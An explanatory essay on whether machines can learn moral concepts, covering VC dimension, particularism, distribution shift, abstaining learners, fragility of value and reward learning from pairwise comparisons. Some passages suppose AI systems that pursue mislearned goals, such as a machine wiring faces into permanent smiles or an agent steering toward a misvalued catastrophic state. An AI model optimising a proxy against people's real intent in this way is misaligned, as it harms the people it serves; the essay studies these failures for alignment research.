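The platitude also includes the stronger idea that similar cases deserve the same verdict unless there is a good reason to distinguish them. This would help a learner, because a label on one case would then be evidence about similar cases. Tsu objects that this idea depends on how we measure similarity. Jadeite and nephrite have different structures and chemical compositions, but we call both jade. They are similar by some measures and dissimilar by others, and Jackson and colleagues do not say which measure applies to ethics.

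Tsu also dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial pattern that nobody would want to deny. It does not seem trivial for a learner, because someone who can recognise the two minerals can classify any number of new stones. A finite learner could also learn a similar disjunction in ethics, such as "stealing or killing", even if particularists are right that it would be too miscellaneous to count as a principle.

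### Is shapelessness special to morality?

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* separates two easily confused claims. The weaker is that no non-moral pattern is part of the meaning of a moral word, and the stronger is that wrong acts share no non-moral pattern at all. The weaker claim would not prevent someone from learning the concept, since people could grasp what "wrong" means and discover the pattern later, much as they understood "water" before they knew its chemistry. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature. The most that anyone explicitly defends is Kirchin's conclusion that the stronger claim is true for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that it could just as well be false for all we know.

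Shapelessness is attractive because no non-moral description seems to pick out exactly the acts a moral word applies to. A person who doesn't understand *cruel* could study a list of cruel acts and still be unable to extend it. Väyrynen argues that the same is true of many words that have nothing to do with value. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of *horse* or *red* that avoids those words. *Painful* is similar, and so are some terms for biological structures, because a structure can keep its role in development even when the genes or cells that produce it change. The lack of a non-moral description for *cruel* shows at most that we can't reduce cruelty to something we could describe without the concept.

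Children learn *horse* from a modest number of horses, although nobody can give them a definition. If moral words are shapeless only in the way *horse* is, their shapelessness is not evidence that they are hard to learn.

Roberts finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to apply an evaluative word as insiders do without engaging with their evaluations. If an outsider couldn't, the best explanation may be that there is no non-evaluative pattern to detect. Whether an outsider could is partly an empirical question, and Delphi's success in predicting crowdworkers' verdicts is relevant evidence. But Delphi was not much of an outsider, because its builders started from a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing, which is full of evaluations.

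### The complexity of moral theories

It is more useful to ask how complex the patterns in morality are than whether they exist. VC dimension can measure this complexity. The philosophers discussed here did not use it, so describing their views in terms of VC dimension requires interpretation.

Suppose that each of 20 features has a fixed weight for or against an act, and that an act is wrong if the total against it exceeds some threshold. The class of such rules has VC dimension 21, one for each weight and one for the threshold. To see that it is at least 21, take the case with none of the features and the 20 cases with exactly one. The threshold can be set to give the first case either verdict, and each weight can then be set to give one of the others either verdict, so the class shatters all 21 cases. It cannot shatter 22, because any 22 cases described by 20 features and a constant must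 satisfy some linear equation, which rules out at least one way of labelling them.

If features can also interact in pairs, each of the 190 pairs gets its own weight, and the VC dimension rises to 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. Adding the 1,140 possible triples brings it to 1,351. With no limit on interactions, each of the 2²⁰ cases can have its own verdict. The last column of the table shows how many labelled cases are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. These numbers come from the formula for finite classes and Sauer's lemma, which limits how many ways a class of a given VC dimension can sort the cases.

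| How reasons combine | VC dimension | Labelled cases that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, added up | 21 | 5,000 |
| Interactions in pairs | 211 | 40,000 |
| Interactions in threes | 1,351 | 207,000 |
| Unlimited interactions | 1,048,576 | 14.5 million |

Fixed weights would also have narrowed down the eight concepts that fitted the teacher's labels about promises, harm and agreement, because they rule out the last three rows of that table. In one of those rows, agreement excuses any act that breaks a promise, but not harm alone. Harming someone who has agreed is therefore wrong unless the act also breaks a promise. No fixed weight allows this, because breaking a promise would have to count in favour of harming someone who has agreed, but against an otherwise innocent act done without agreement.

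An interaction between two features can make a broken promise count against an act in some cases and in its favour in others. Suppose a broken promise and harm each count 1 against an act, but the combination of a broken promise and agreement counts 3 in its favour. An act is wrong if the total against it is above zero. Harm with agreement totals 1, so it is wrong. Adding a broken promise brings the total to 2 − 3 = −1, so the act is not wrong. Pairwise interactions of this kind can produce all eight rows.

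### Ross, Dancy and Holton on this scale

W. D. Ross held that there are several basic duties, such as gratitude, and that each always counts in favour of the acts that fulfil it, even if a conflicting duty is more important. He did not offer exceptionless principles for deciding what to do when duties conflict, so he did not commit himself to fixed weights. His view therefore may not belong in the first row of the table, though that seems the obvious place for it.

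A theory that fixes only the direction in which each feature counts is far harder to learn. Suppose that all 20 features count against an act. There are 184,756 possible cases with exactly ten of these features. None of them has all the features of another plus an extra one, so a verdict on one doesn't constrain the verdict on any other, and the class shatters the whole set. By the lower bound in Skalse's overview, a learner would need at least 115,000 labelled cases for some target and some source. Knowing that lying always counts against an act is therefore of limited use to a learner who doesn't know how much it counts.

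Under Dancy's *holism*, a reason need not always count in the same direction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a remark's humour is usually a reason to make it. Offensiveness can defeat that reason, a receptive audience can enable it, and an unduly sombre mood can strengthen it. In each case, two features interact. If the audience's receptiveness matters only in some settings, three features interact.

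Holism is compatible with almost any position on the scale. It says that a reason could count differently in another case, so holism could be true even if every reason actually has the same weight every time. It is also compatible with strict principles, because a principle can state exactly when a reason counts. For example, on one reading of Kant, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when both the act and the happiness are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

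Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person could be reliable in new circumstances only if there were a finite number of reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affected them in regular ways. Learning theory supports a version of this argument, because a class of concepts with few interactions can be learned from far fewer examples. Opponents object that McKeever and Ridge overestimate wise people, who may fail in utterly novel circumstances. Dancy replies more generally that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". That may be a good reason for philosophers not to look for them, but a learner can rely on an accidental pattern as long as it holds in the cases it meets.

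Selim Berker argues that particularists need a stronger claim than holism, namely that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. With 20 features, a finite formula always exists, because someone could in principle list the verdict on every case. The claim therefore requires infinitely many relevant features, and if they can combine in any way, the VC dimension is infinite. Berker objects that it is then hard to make sense of a reason "counting in favour" of an act. The learner has a similar problem, because if features can combine in any way, finding out that a joke was welcome at one party is no evidence about jokes at the next.

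According to Richard Holton's *principled particularism*, every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Holton adds an implicit condition, "that's it", to each principle. For example, lying is wrong if that's it, meaning that no other principle overrides this one given the facts of the case. With this condition, the principle has no exceptions, but new circumstances can always bring in another principle that overrides it.

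If Holton is correct, a learner that has to state its answer as a finite list of principles can never be exactly right, but it might still be approximately right. Suppose one principle settles half of the cases that people meet, another settles a quarter, another an eighth, and so on. The first five principles then leave about 3% of cases unsettled. But if the cases came from a different source, principles that settled few of the original cases might settle most of the new ones, so no fixed number of principles is enough for every source.

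### Simplicity depends on the starting features

Every number in the table depends on how the learner describes the cases. For example, critical words are hostile when sincere but can be friendly banter when ironic, while praise is friendly when sincere and hostile when ironic. A rule that identifies hostile remarks from their words and tone needs an interaction between the two, because the effect of each depends on the other. If there were 20 such signals and each reversed the meaning of the rest, all 20 would have to interact, and the rule would belong in the bottom row.

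Suppose a second learner has the same teacher and is trying to learn the same set of wrong remarks as the first. This learner can already tell whether a remark is hostile, and only needs to find out whether hostile remarks are wrong. It might consider four candidates: only hostile remarks are wrong, only non-hostile remarks are wrong, all remarks are wrong, or none are. With the same tolerances as before, 88 labelled cases are enough.

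This gives a clearer version of McDowell's point. People who share a form of life start with features that make their moral words simple, and an outsider may lack those features. That makes the concept harder for the outsider to learn, but not impossible. The outsider might acquire the features by learning the language or living with its speakers, and many of the examples needed for that would not be moral verdicts. Researchers have begun to test whether machines learn human values more easily if they represent the world as people do.

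Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that successful learning needs a pattern, but wrong if they think this shows that the pattern is simple in terms available to everyone. Outsiders may also fail to see a grouping even when there is a pattern in the non-moral facts for them to find.

### Neural networks and particularism

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how we could classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini explored this by training simple recurrent networks to classify moral cases. A recurrent network takes in a description piece by piece and carries forward information from earlier pieces. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses these models to question whether networks support Dancy's view.

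Guarini's argument relies on *surveyable* standards, which are limited in length and complexity. When we argue by analogy, we judge that some cases resemble each other more than others do, and in several respects at once. Guarini treats surveyable standards about what counts for or against an act as attempts to describe those respects, and doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain why similarity comes in degrees. A trained network also arranges cases by similarity, and Guarini uses the same kind of standard to interpret that arrangement.

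A network with a fixed number of weights is a finite rule, even if nobody programmed any principles into it. Its success on new cases could show at most that the pattern in moral concepts is too complicated to survey, not that there is no pattern. That would support Garfield's doubts about finding a short statement of the pattern, but it would not make the pattern unlearnable.

Many particularists could accept that moral concepts have a pattern. In its strongest defensible version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes it, the view is that there may be some moral principles, but rational moral thought does not depend on them, and they are "at best crutches" for a morally sensitive person. A person could judge well without consulting principles and still follow a pattern. Similarly, people can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar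 has rules.

### Are values learnable only if they are low-dimensional?

An informal argument about AI ties learnability directly to the number of features. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that evolution could influence human motivation only through a small number of channels. This bottleneck might have made human values inconsistent, but it might also mean that they vary along few enough dimensions for a machine to learn.

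The post relies on a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning from an expert's demonstrations. The expert's goal is a weighted sum of k features, which the learner knows in advance. It is enough to have m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²).

Here γ determines how far ahead behaviour matters, which is about 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and about 100 when γ = 0.99. The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives these numbers.

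| Steps ahead | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The formula gives a number of samples that is sufficient for learning complex values, but fewer might be enough. It therefore doesn't show that learning them takes at least 20 billion samples, the condition under which the post says "we are doomed". Similarly, the bound of 222 million labelled cases did not show that a neural network could not learn moral verdicts. The number of samples also grows only slightly faster than in proportion to k. With 100 times as many features, the formula gives about 180 times as many demonstrations, which is a large increase but far smaller than the growth caused by unlimited interactions.

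The more serious gap is the assumption that the learner already has the right features. One commenter on the post defends the low-dimensional view by pointing out that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can control many kinds of bad behaviour. Another replies that a model may also have a single direction for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already represents what elephants, or good acts, are like. The second commenter also doubts that simple reward signals in the brain imply simple values, because people also learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience.

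The post proposes a test in which a model predicts people's answers to questions that compare two options. The model's accuracy should improve quickly at first and then level off, at around 150 comparisons if values have about ten dimensions. This result would suggest that a learner with suitable features needs few examples of human values, but it wouldn't show how many examples the learner had needed to acquire those features.

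## What happens when new cases are unlike the training cases?

PAC learning's sample sizes apply only if new cases come from the same source as the training cases. When they come from a different source, there is a *distribution shift*. Suppose that breaking a promise becomes permissible when the stakes reach 10,000, but every training case has stakes below 100. The teacher correctly labels all of these cases "wrong", so the rule "always wrong" fits every label and will pass any test on fresh cases from the same source. If the learner then works in disaster relief, it will misjudge every case with stakes of 10,000 or more.

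A million more labels below 100 would not help, because "always wrong" and every threshold from 100 up would fit them equally well. A learner that picks the lowest threshold that fits would choose about 100. It would have the same perfect record on the training cases but make the opposite mistakes, permitting wrong breaches between 100 and 9,999 and judging correctly above that.

Part of the guarantee still holds if the only change is in how common the cases are. If no case is more than k times as common as it was in training, the error rate can be at most k times as high. Suppose that stakes of 10,000 or more occur in one training case in 1,000 but in one new case in ten, so that k is 100. A learner with a 5% error rate in training could be wrong about every high-stakes case. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% on the new cases, it needs a rate of 0.05% in training, which takes about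 6,000 labelled cases instead of 59. If the training source never produces high-stakes cases, no value of k is large enough.

A covariate shift is a change in the cases that leaves the correct verdicts unchanged. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee against every such shift needs either assumptions about structure or a learner that sometimes declines to act. The promise example includes one structural assumption, that averting more harm never makes an excuse worse. This would be enough if the threshold were 50, because a permitted breach at 60 would settle every case above it. With a threshold of 10,000, however, the assumption does not help, because no training case is a permitted breach.

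### Smiles and tanks

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley-faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would not make a mistake that any human could avoid.

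Yudkowsky answers that being able to tell two things apart is different from knowing which category each belongs in. Suppose the positive examples are three smiles and the negative examples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A machine could detect every difference between a smile and a microscopic smiley-face, but the labels would fit a concept that includes both just as well as one that includes only the smile.

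Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photos perfectly. But it did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The extra 100 photos could not reveal this because their weather differed in the same way.

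Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, report a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in Dietterich's laboratory distinguished types of bug on microscope slides very accurately. The laboratory had prepared the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was telling the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. Cases can also change in response to the learner, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a new filter.

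Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about moral concepts, which is that new technology can raise considerations that did not affect the old labels. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it was murder to switch off life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. This argument is convincing if the learner has only the pictures, but less convincing if it also knows a lot about why people value being alive, since that knowledge is relevant to Schiavo's case too.

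*Magical Categories* also uses a counting argument. There are 2^65,536 black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and vastly more ways to sort them into smiles and other things. Like the count of 256 concepts of wrongness, this shows that a learner needs an inductive bias, but not that any actual learner's bias is bad. Present-day language models do reject the microscopic smiley-faces when asked about them.

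Even a perfect concept of a smile would not fix Hibbard's plan. Yudkowsky points out that a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard wanted people to be happy, so this failure comes from choosing the wrong target. The failure would be just as hard to notice in advance, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people.

### A limit on mistakes

Jessica Taylor's *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* (2015) discusses guarantees that could answer Yudkowsky's objection. One comes from *online learning*, in which cases arrive one at a time and the learner finds out the correct verdict after judging each one. The theory doesn't assume anything about where the cases come from, so an opponent could choose them.

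If the class H is finite and contains the correct concept, the learner can use a majority vote. It keeps every candidate that fits the verdicts so far and judges each new case as most of them do. When the vote is mistaken, at least half of the remaining candidates were mistaken, and the learner drops them. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M candidates remain. The correct one is always among them, so |H|/2^M is at least 1, and therefore

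M ≤ log₂|H|.

*Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) calls this method the halving algorithm. If the candidates are the thresholds from 1 to 1,000,000 and "always wrong", the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, however many cases it classifies.

The limit does not determine when the mistakes happen. Suppose again that the threshold is 10,000, and that the learner has seen breaches at every level of stakes below 100 and none at higher stakes. It has correctly judged them all wrong, because most candidates call low-stakes breaches wrong. The next breach has stakes of 20,000. Of the remaining candidates, 19,901 permit it and 980,001 forbid it, so the learner wrongly forbids it. The learner's first mistake therefore comes in the first case where much is at stake. Taylor notes that one error could fall on a pivotal decision.

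For some infinite classes, there is no limit on the number of mistakes a learner can make. Suppose that harm can take any value between 0 and 1. An opponent can always present a breach with a harm level halfway between the highest known to be wrong and the lowest known to be permitted, wait for the learner's judgement, and declare the opposite. Some threshold always fits these verdicts, so the learner can be wrong every time. The VC dimension of this class is still 1, and a PAC learner needs only 59 labelled cases.

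### Asking the right questions

To avoid a mistake at 20,000, a learner could ask about high stakes before any such case arrives. This is *active learning*, and its questions work like the membership queries in Valiant's model. If the threshold lies between 1 and 1,000, the learner first asks whether a breach at 500 is wrong, which leaves 500 candidates. Each further question halves the candidates again, so ten questions in total are enough to find the threshold, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

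The method works badly when no question divides the candidates evenly. Taylor's example is a basic rule with many variants, each differing from it on one case, such as "everything is permitted" and the rules that forbid just one act. If the basic rule is correct, each question eliminates only one variant, so with 20 yes-or-no features the learner must ask about all 1,048,576 cases to be certain.

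Taylor suggests that the learner might prefer the basic rule because its description is shorter, but does not know whether this works. In a rough calculation, naming one exceptional case takes about 20 bits, so a prior that halves a rule's weight for each extra bit gives each variant about a millionth of the basic rule's weight. There are about a million variants, so together they weigh about as much as the basic rule. The learner can then be very confident about any one case picked at random, but should think it about as likely as not that an exception exists somewhere.

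Unbounded stakes cause a different problem. If the learner knows that a threshold exists but not how high it is, it can ask whether breaking a promise is permitted at stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a threshold of 10,000, it first hears "permitted" at 16,384, on its fifteenth question, and it needs 13 more to find the exact value. But if breaking a promise is always wrong, every answer is "wrong" and the learner keeps doubling the stakes without end.

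The questions may also be poor ones to ask people. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that a learner looking for the most ambiguous cases may ask about weird ones instead of informative ones. A question about breaking a promise to avert harm of 16,384 may be one of the weird ones, since few people have a settled opinion about it.

### Declining to judge

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a more cautious learner, which keeps every candidate concept consistent with the verdicts so far. If all of them agree about a new case, the learner gives their verdict. If any disagree, it abstains and a teacher supplies the answer, which eliminates at least one candidate. Provided that the correct concept is among the |H| original candidates, the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times and never makes a mistake.

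This learner would not have forbidden the breach at 20,000. Its candidates would have given different verdicts, so it would have requested the answer and learned that the breach was permitted. But abstaining can lead to many requests. If the breaches instead arrive at stakes of 100, 101, 102 and so on, each "wrong" eliminates one threshold, and the learner needs 9,901 answers to establish that the threshold is 10,000.

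For conjunctions of n features, a learner that guesses "not permitted" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh note that a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain a number of times proportional to 2^(n/2).

Allowing a learner even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of times it must abstain. According to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016), a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions, where |H| is the number of candidate concepts. For a million candidates, this limit is 1,000,000 abstentions if no mistakes are allowed and 2,000 if one is.

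| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how bad the worst possible mistake would be, because the learner cannot choose which case its one mistake will be on.

Taylor and colleagues point out two limits on learners that abstain rather than err. Efficient methods exist only for simple classes of concepts, such as small finite ones. The correct concept must also be in the class, because otherwise all the remaining candidates can agree on a wrong verdict. If every candidate ignores consent, for example, a difference in consent will never make the learner abstain.

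### Abstaining less often

A learner that abstains whenever the candidates disagree may abstain on every new act, even without a shift. This happens, for example, when the learner knows only that at most one act is forbidden.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more selective way to abstain and gave the first useful guarantees for arbitrary training and test sources. Its learner sees a batch of unlabelled new cases before it judges any of them. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) adds a fixed penalty α for each abstention, with a penalty of 1 for each mistake. The learner chooses when to abstain so as to minimise its average penalty, assuming that the least favourable of the remaining candidates is correct.

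Suppose the loss is α = 0.1 for abstaining on a case and 1 for judging it wrongly, and the batch contains 1,000 different acts. If at most one act is forbidden, permitting everything gives an average loss of at most 0.001, while abstaining on everything gives 0.1, so the learner permits everything. In the promise example, suppose a tenth of the new cases have stakes far above 100. Judging these could add as much as 0.1 to the average loss, while abstaining on them adds 0.01, so the learner abstains on those cases.

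Kalai and Kanade prove that, with n labelled and n new cases, the expected average cost is at most

α × D + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where d is the VC dimension and D is the distance between the two sources, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never produce the same case. For the promise thresholds, with n = 1,000 and D = 0.1, this comes to about 0.033. If the sources have nothing in common, the guarantee allows the learner to abstain on every case.

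Like PAC learning's error rate, the average can hide a serious mistake. The learner that permitted all 1,000 acts may have permitted the only forbidden one, which would average out to a thousandth of a mistake per case even if that act was an atrocity.

### One irreparable mistake

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assign each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe. The learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, so many safe decisions cannot make up for a disastrous one, as they could in an average. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 decisions has only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

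Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do but gets no other feedback. They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the loss in safety limited by the distance between the two. Even so, they prove that in the worst case the learner either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

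The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Plaut and colleagues give a method for such classes. As the number of decisions grows, the learner's total risk beyond the mentor's own shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. The method also works for thresholds on a continuous scale if the opponent can choose only a spread of cases, not the exact case each time.

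The assumption about similarity is hard to satisfy in ethics. For example, adding "to save a child" to "killing a bear" reversed Delphi's judgment. A suitable measure of distance would have to put such cases far apart, so it would already have to reflect many of the morally important differences. The mentor must also be good and available before the learner has to act.

### When the learner's categories differ from ours

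All of these methods treat a concept as a function from descriptions to verdicts. Taylor asks whose descriptions these are. People might label written accounts of broken promises, while a machine represents the world with thousands of internal numbers that nobody knows how to translate. One of those numbers might track hospital admissions, which happened to rise and fall with harm in every training case. A rule based on that number would fit all the labels but fail when the harm was to someone's reputation. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding what in a machine's representation corresponds to a human category.

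According to one argument, there may be no program that can automatically and safely extend a concept beyond a narrow set of examples. Suppose a machine guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. A program reads the machine's internal state and answers the question "is the diamond in the vault?" People can label only easy cases. The program must never answer yes when the diamond is gone, and it must correctly answer yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

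If such a program existed, people could add its new correct answers to the easy cases and run the procedure again. As long as each round added something, the program would keep extending the human concept, perhaps to every possible case. But extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, the dog would look healthy but starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth, whereas a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The examples contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it is hard to see how the program could have learned which of these changes matters.

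This puzzle does not prove impossibility. The procedure might stop growing long before it reached the strange cases. A program could also answer no whenever a question became ambiguous, and the machine could look for plans in which the diamond was clearly safe. The reply is that recognising when a concept is ambiguous also takes knowledge of human values, since geometry alone gives no reason to treat mirror-imaging as more dangerous than rotation. This reply is strong against a learner that has only the easy examples but weaker against one that has learned about dogs, food and owners from other sources, though such a learner would no longer be working from a narrow set of examples.

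The argument also depends heavily on the requirement that the program never wrongly answer yes. A program allowed rare errors could not safely use its own answers as labels, so the argument would not apply to it.

### Optimising values that are almost right

Unlike the learners discussed so far, a machine that searches for the best plan chooses its own new cases, and it tends to choose extreme ones. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is *fragile* under such a search, meaning that a slightly wrong version of human values could lead to a worthless world. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models this fragility mathematically.

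In the model, a function f gives each possible state of the world its true value to humans, between 0 and 1. Training gives the agent its own function g and guarantees only that g is close to f in some specified way. The agent then optimises, which makes states with high g more probable as its power grows. Cross and colleagues call g *catastrophic* if this drives the expected true value to its lowest possible level from every starting point and under every method of optimising.

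In the simplest version, there are finitely many states and training guarantees that f and g disagree on at most a share β of them. If humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic g can meet this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, because a single disagreement is enough. If g agrees with f everywhere except at the worst state, and gives that state the value 1, the agent will aim for it.

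Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches.

| Setting | True value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four but causes a crash. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and the agent could be right about all but one and still cause the worst outcome.

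The condition is looser if humans regard some states as perfect. If f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g must then disagree with f on all the perfect states and at least one other. If 10,000 of the million or so settings were perfect, g could be wrong about 10,000 settings without being catastrophic. But a g that isn't catastrophic can still lead to a bad outcome, because *catastrophic* means that every method of optimising ends badly. If g gives the worst state a 1 and is otherwise correct, the worst state ties with the perfect ones, and some optimisers will choose it.

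Optimising g is safe when g is close to f in every state. Suppose g is never more than α away from f. The agent picks the state it rates highest, so it rates that state at least as high as the truly best one. Each rating is off by at most α, so the chosen state is at most 2α worse than the best. On the railway, an agent whose ratings were all within 0.05 of the true values would get a true value of at least 0.8, so it would have to let both trains go straight. But a random sample of labelled states cannot establish this closeness, because it may leave out the one state that g gets badly wrong.

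Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, where each state is a point described by n numbers between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that, for states drawn from some smooth distribution, f and g differ by more than α with probability less than β. The researchers prove that for every f and all positive α and β, some catastrophic g meets this condition. They use a similar construction, giving g a spike at the worst state so thin that a random sample would probably miss it.

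A limit on how steeply values can change would rule out the thinnest spikes. Suppose n = 1 and neither function changes by more than 5 per unit of distance. At the bottom of a catastrophe, f is 0 and g is 1. The gap can close by at most 10 per unit, so it takes a distance of at least 0.09 to shrink to α = 0.1. If states are drawn uniformly, a test with β below 0.09 would exclude every catastrophic g. With ten numbers per state, and distance measured by the largest difference in any of them, β would have to be below 0.09¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion.

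These theorems establish that catastrophic functions exist but, as Cross and colleagues stress, not how likely training is to produce one. A function that matches human values everywhere except for a spike at the worst possible state is not a natural thing to learn. If training favours simple functions, such a spike might be very improbable, but calculating its probability would require knowing which functions count as simple for that training process.

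Their last result covers a less contrived case, in which the agent cares about everything humans care about but weighs it differently. Suppose a restaurant's owner and the agent that buys its ingredients both want many meals and satisfied customers. If the agent gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest food and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that wrong weights can lead to any outcome in which nothing could improve without something else getting worse, so the potential harm depends on how bad the worst of those outcomes is. A learner that has found all the right moral considerations may therefore still need accurate weights before anyone lets it optimise.

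Cross and colleagues favour designs that optimise less, such as *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top-rated share of the available actions. Suppose a quantilizer badly misjudges one action in 100,000 and picks from its top 1%. Even if all the misjudged actions are in that top 1%, they make up only one in 1,000 of the actions there. An agent that always took its top-rated action could pick a misjudged one every time. The quantilizer's risk still accumulates, and over 1,000 independent choices it could have a 63% chance of picking at least one misjudged action.

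## Can values be recovered from choices and comparisons?

A learner often has to infer people's values from which options they choose or how they act, because people rarely label acts for it. It usually represents those values with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or act a number, with higher numbers for better ones. For example, a company that has collected people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers can fit a reward function that predicts those choices.

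### From choices to numbers

The same person may choose differently on different days, so the learner needs a model of how choices depend on rewards. Under the standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%. The natural logarithm of the odds in favour of A is simply the difference r(A) − r(B).

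Suppose a first-time novelist asks a friend for an opinion of the book, and judges compare three replies: tactful criticism, a flattering lie and an insult. The judges choose the criticism over the lie 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the criticism's reward is 1 higher than the lie's. They choose the lie over the insult 88% of the time, so the lie's reward is 2 higher than the insult's. The rewards could then be 3, 2 and 0. The model also predicts that the judges will choose the criticism over the insult 95% of the time, which could turn out to be false.

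Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a reward function fits all the choice probabilities exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here they do, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. If the judges had chosen the criticism over the insult only 80% of the time, the sum would be about 1.6, and no reward function would fit. According to research reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), if judges follow the model, the usual statistical method recovers the true rewards as comparisons accumulate.

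### What comparisons leave open

Even then, the learner recovers only the differences between rewards. Rewards of 103, 102 and 100 predict the same choices as 3, 2 and 0, or −7, −8 and −10. Comparisons therefore don't show whether the best reply is good or merely the least bad, so they cannot fix the boundary of a concept like *permitted*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when people compare only answers to the same prompt, the unknown constant added to the rewards can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't matter for an agent that only has to pick the best available answer, but it does for one that should decline when every answer is bad, unless declining is one of the options people compare.

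The comparisons must also link all the options. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that without these links, the standard estimate is not unique. If judges compare lies only with other lies and insults only with other insults, their comparisons don't show whether the worst lie is worse than the worst insult.

A learner that doesn't know how erratic the judges are also cannot recover the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 30, 20 and 0 with ten times as much noise produce the same choices as 3, 2 and 0. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that, for rewards with bell-shaped noise, two absolute judgements about each answer restore both the zero point and the scale. Judges could say, for example, whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent.

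Noise of a known kind is useful to the learner. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what a learner could recover from unlimited data. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the replies, so the criticism, the lie and the insult could have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, or 100, 2 and 0. The difference matters when choices involve risk. Under the first set of rewards, telling the lie for certain is better than a coin toss between the criticism and the insult (2 against an average of 1.5), but under the second, the coin toss is better (an average of 50 against 2). Erratic judges also reveal the sizes of the differences because they make more mistakes when options are close, but this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

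Watching what people do reveals less about their values than asking them to compare outcomes. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that cures half of the patients and does nothing for the rest, and the learner works out that prescribing it is worth 5 on average. A cure might be worth 10 and no change 0, or the other way round. The difference doesn't matter as long as the drug stays the same. But if an improved version cures everyone, prescribing it is worth 10 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of acts change, a reward function that fits all the earlier behaviour can assign any value to the affected acts. Asking the doctor to compare a cured patient with an uncured one would show which of the two reward functions is right.

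### The same behaviour from opposite values

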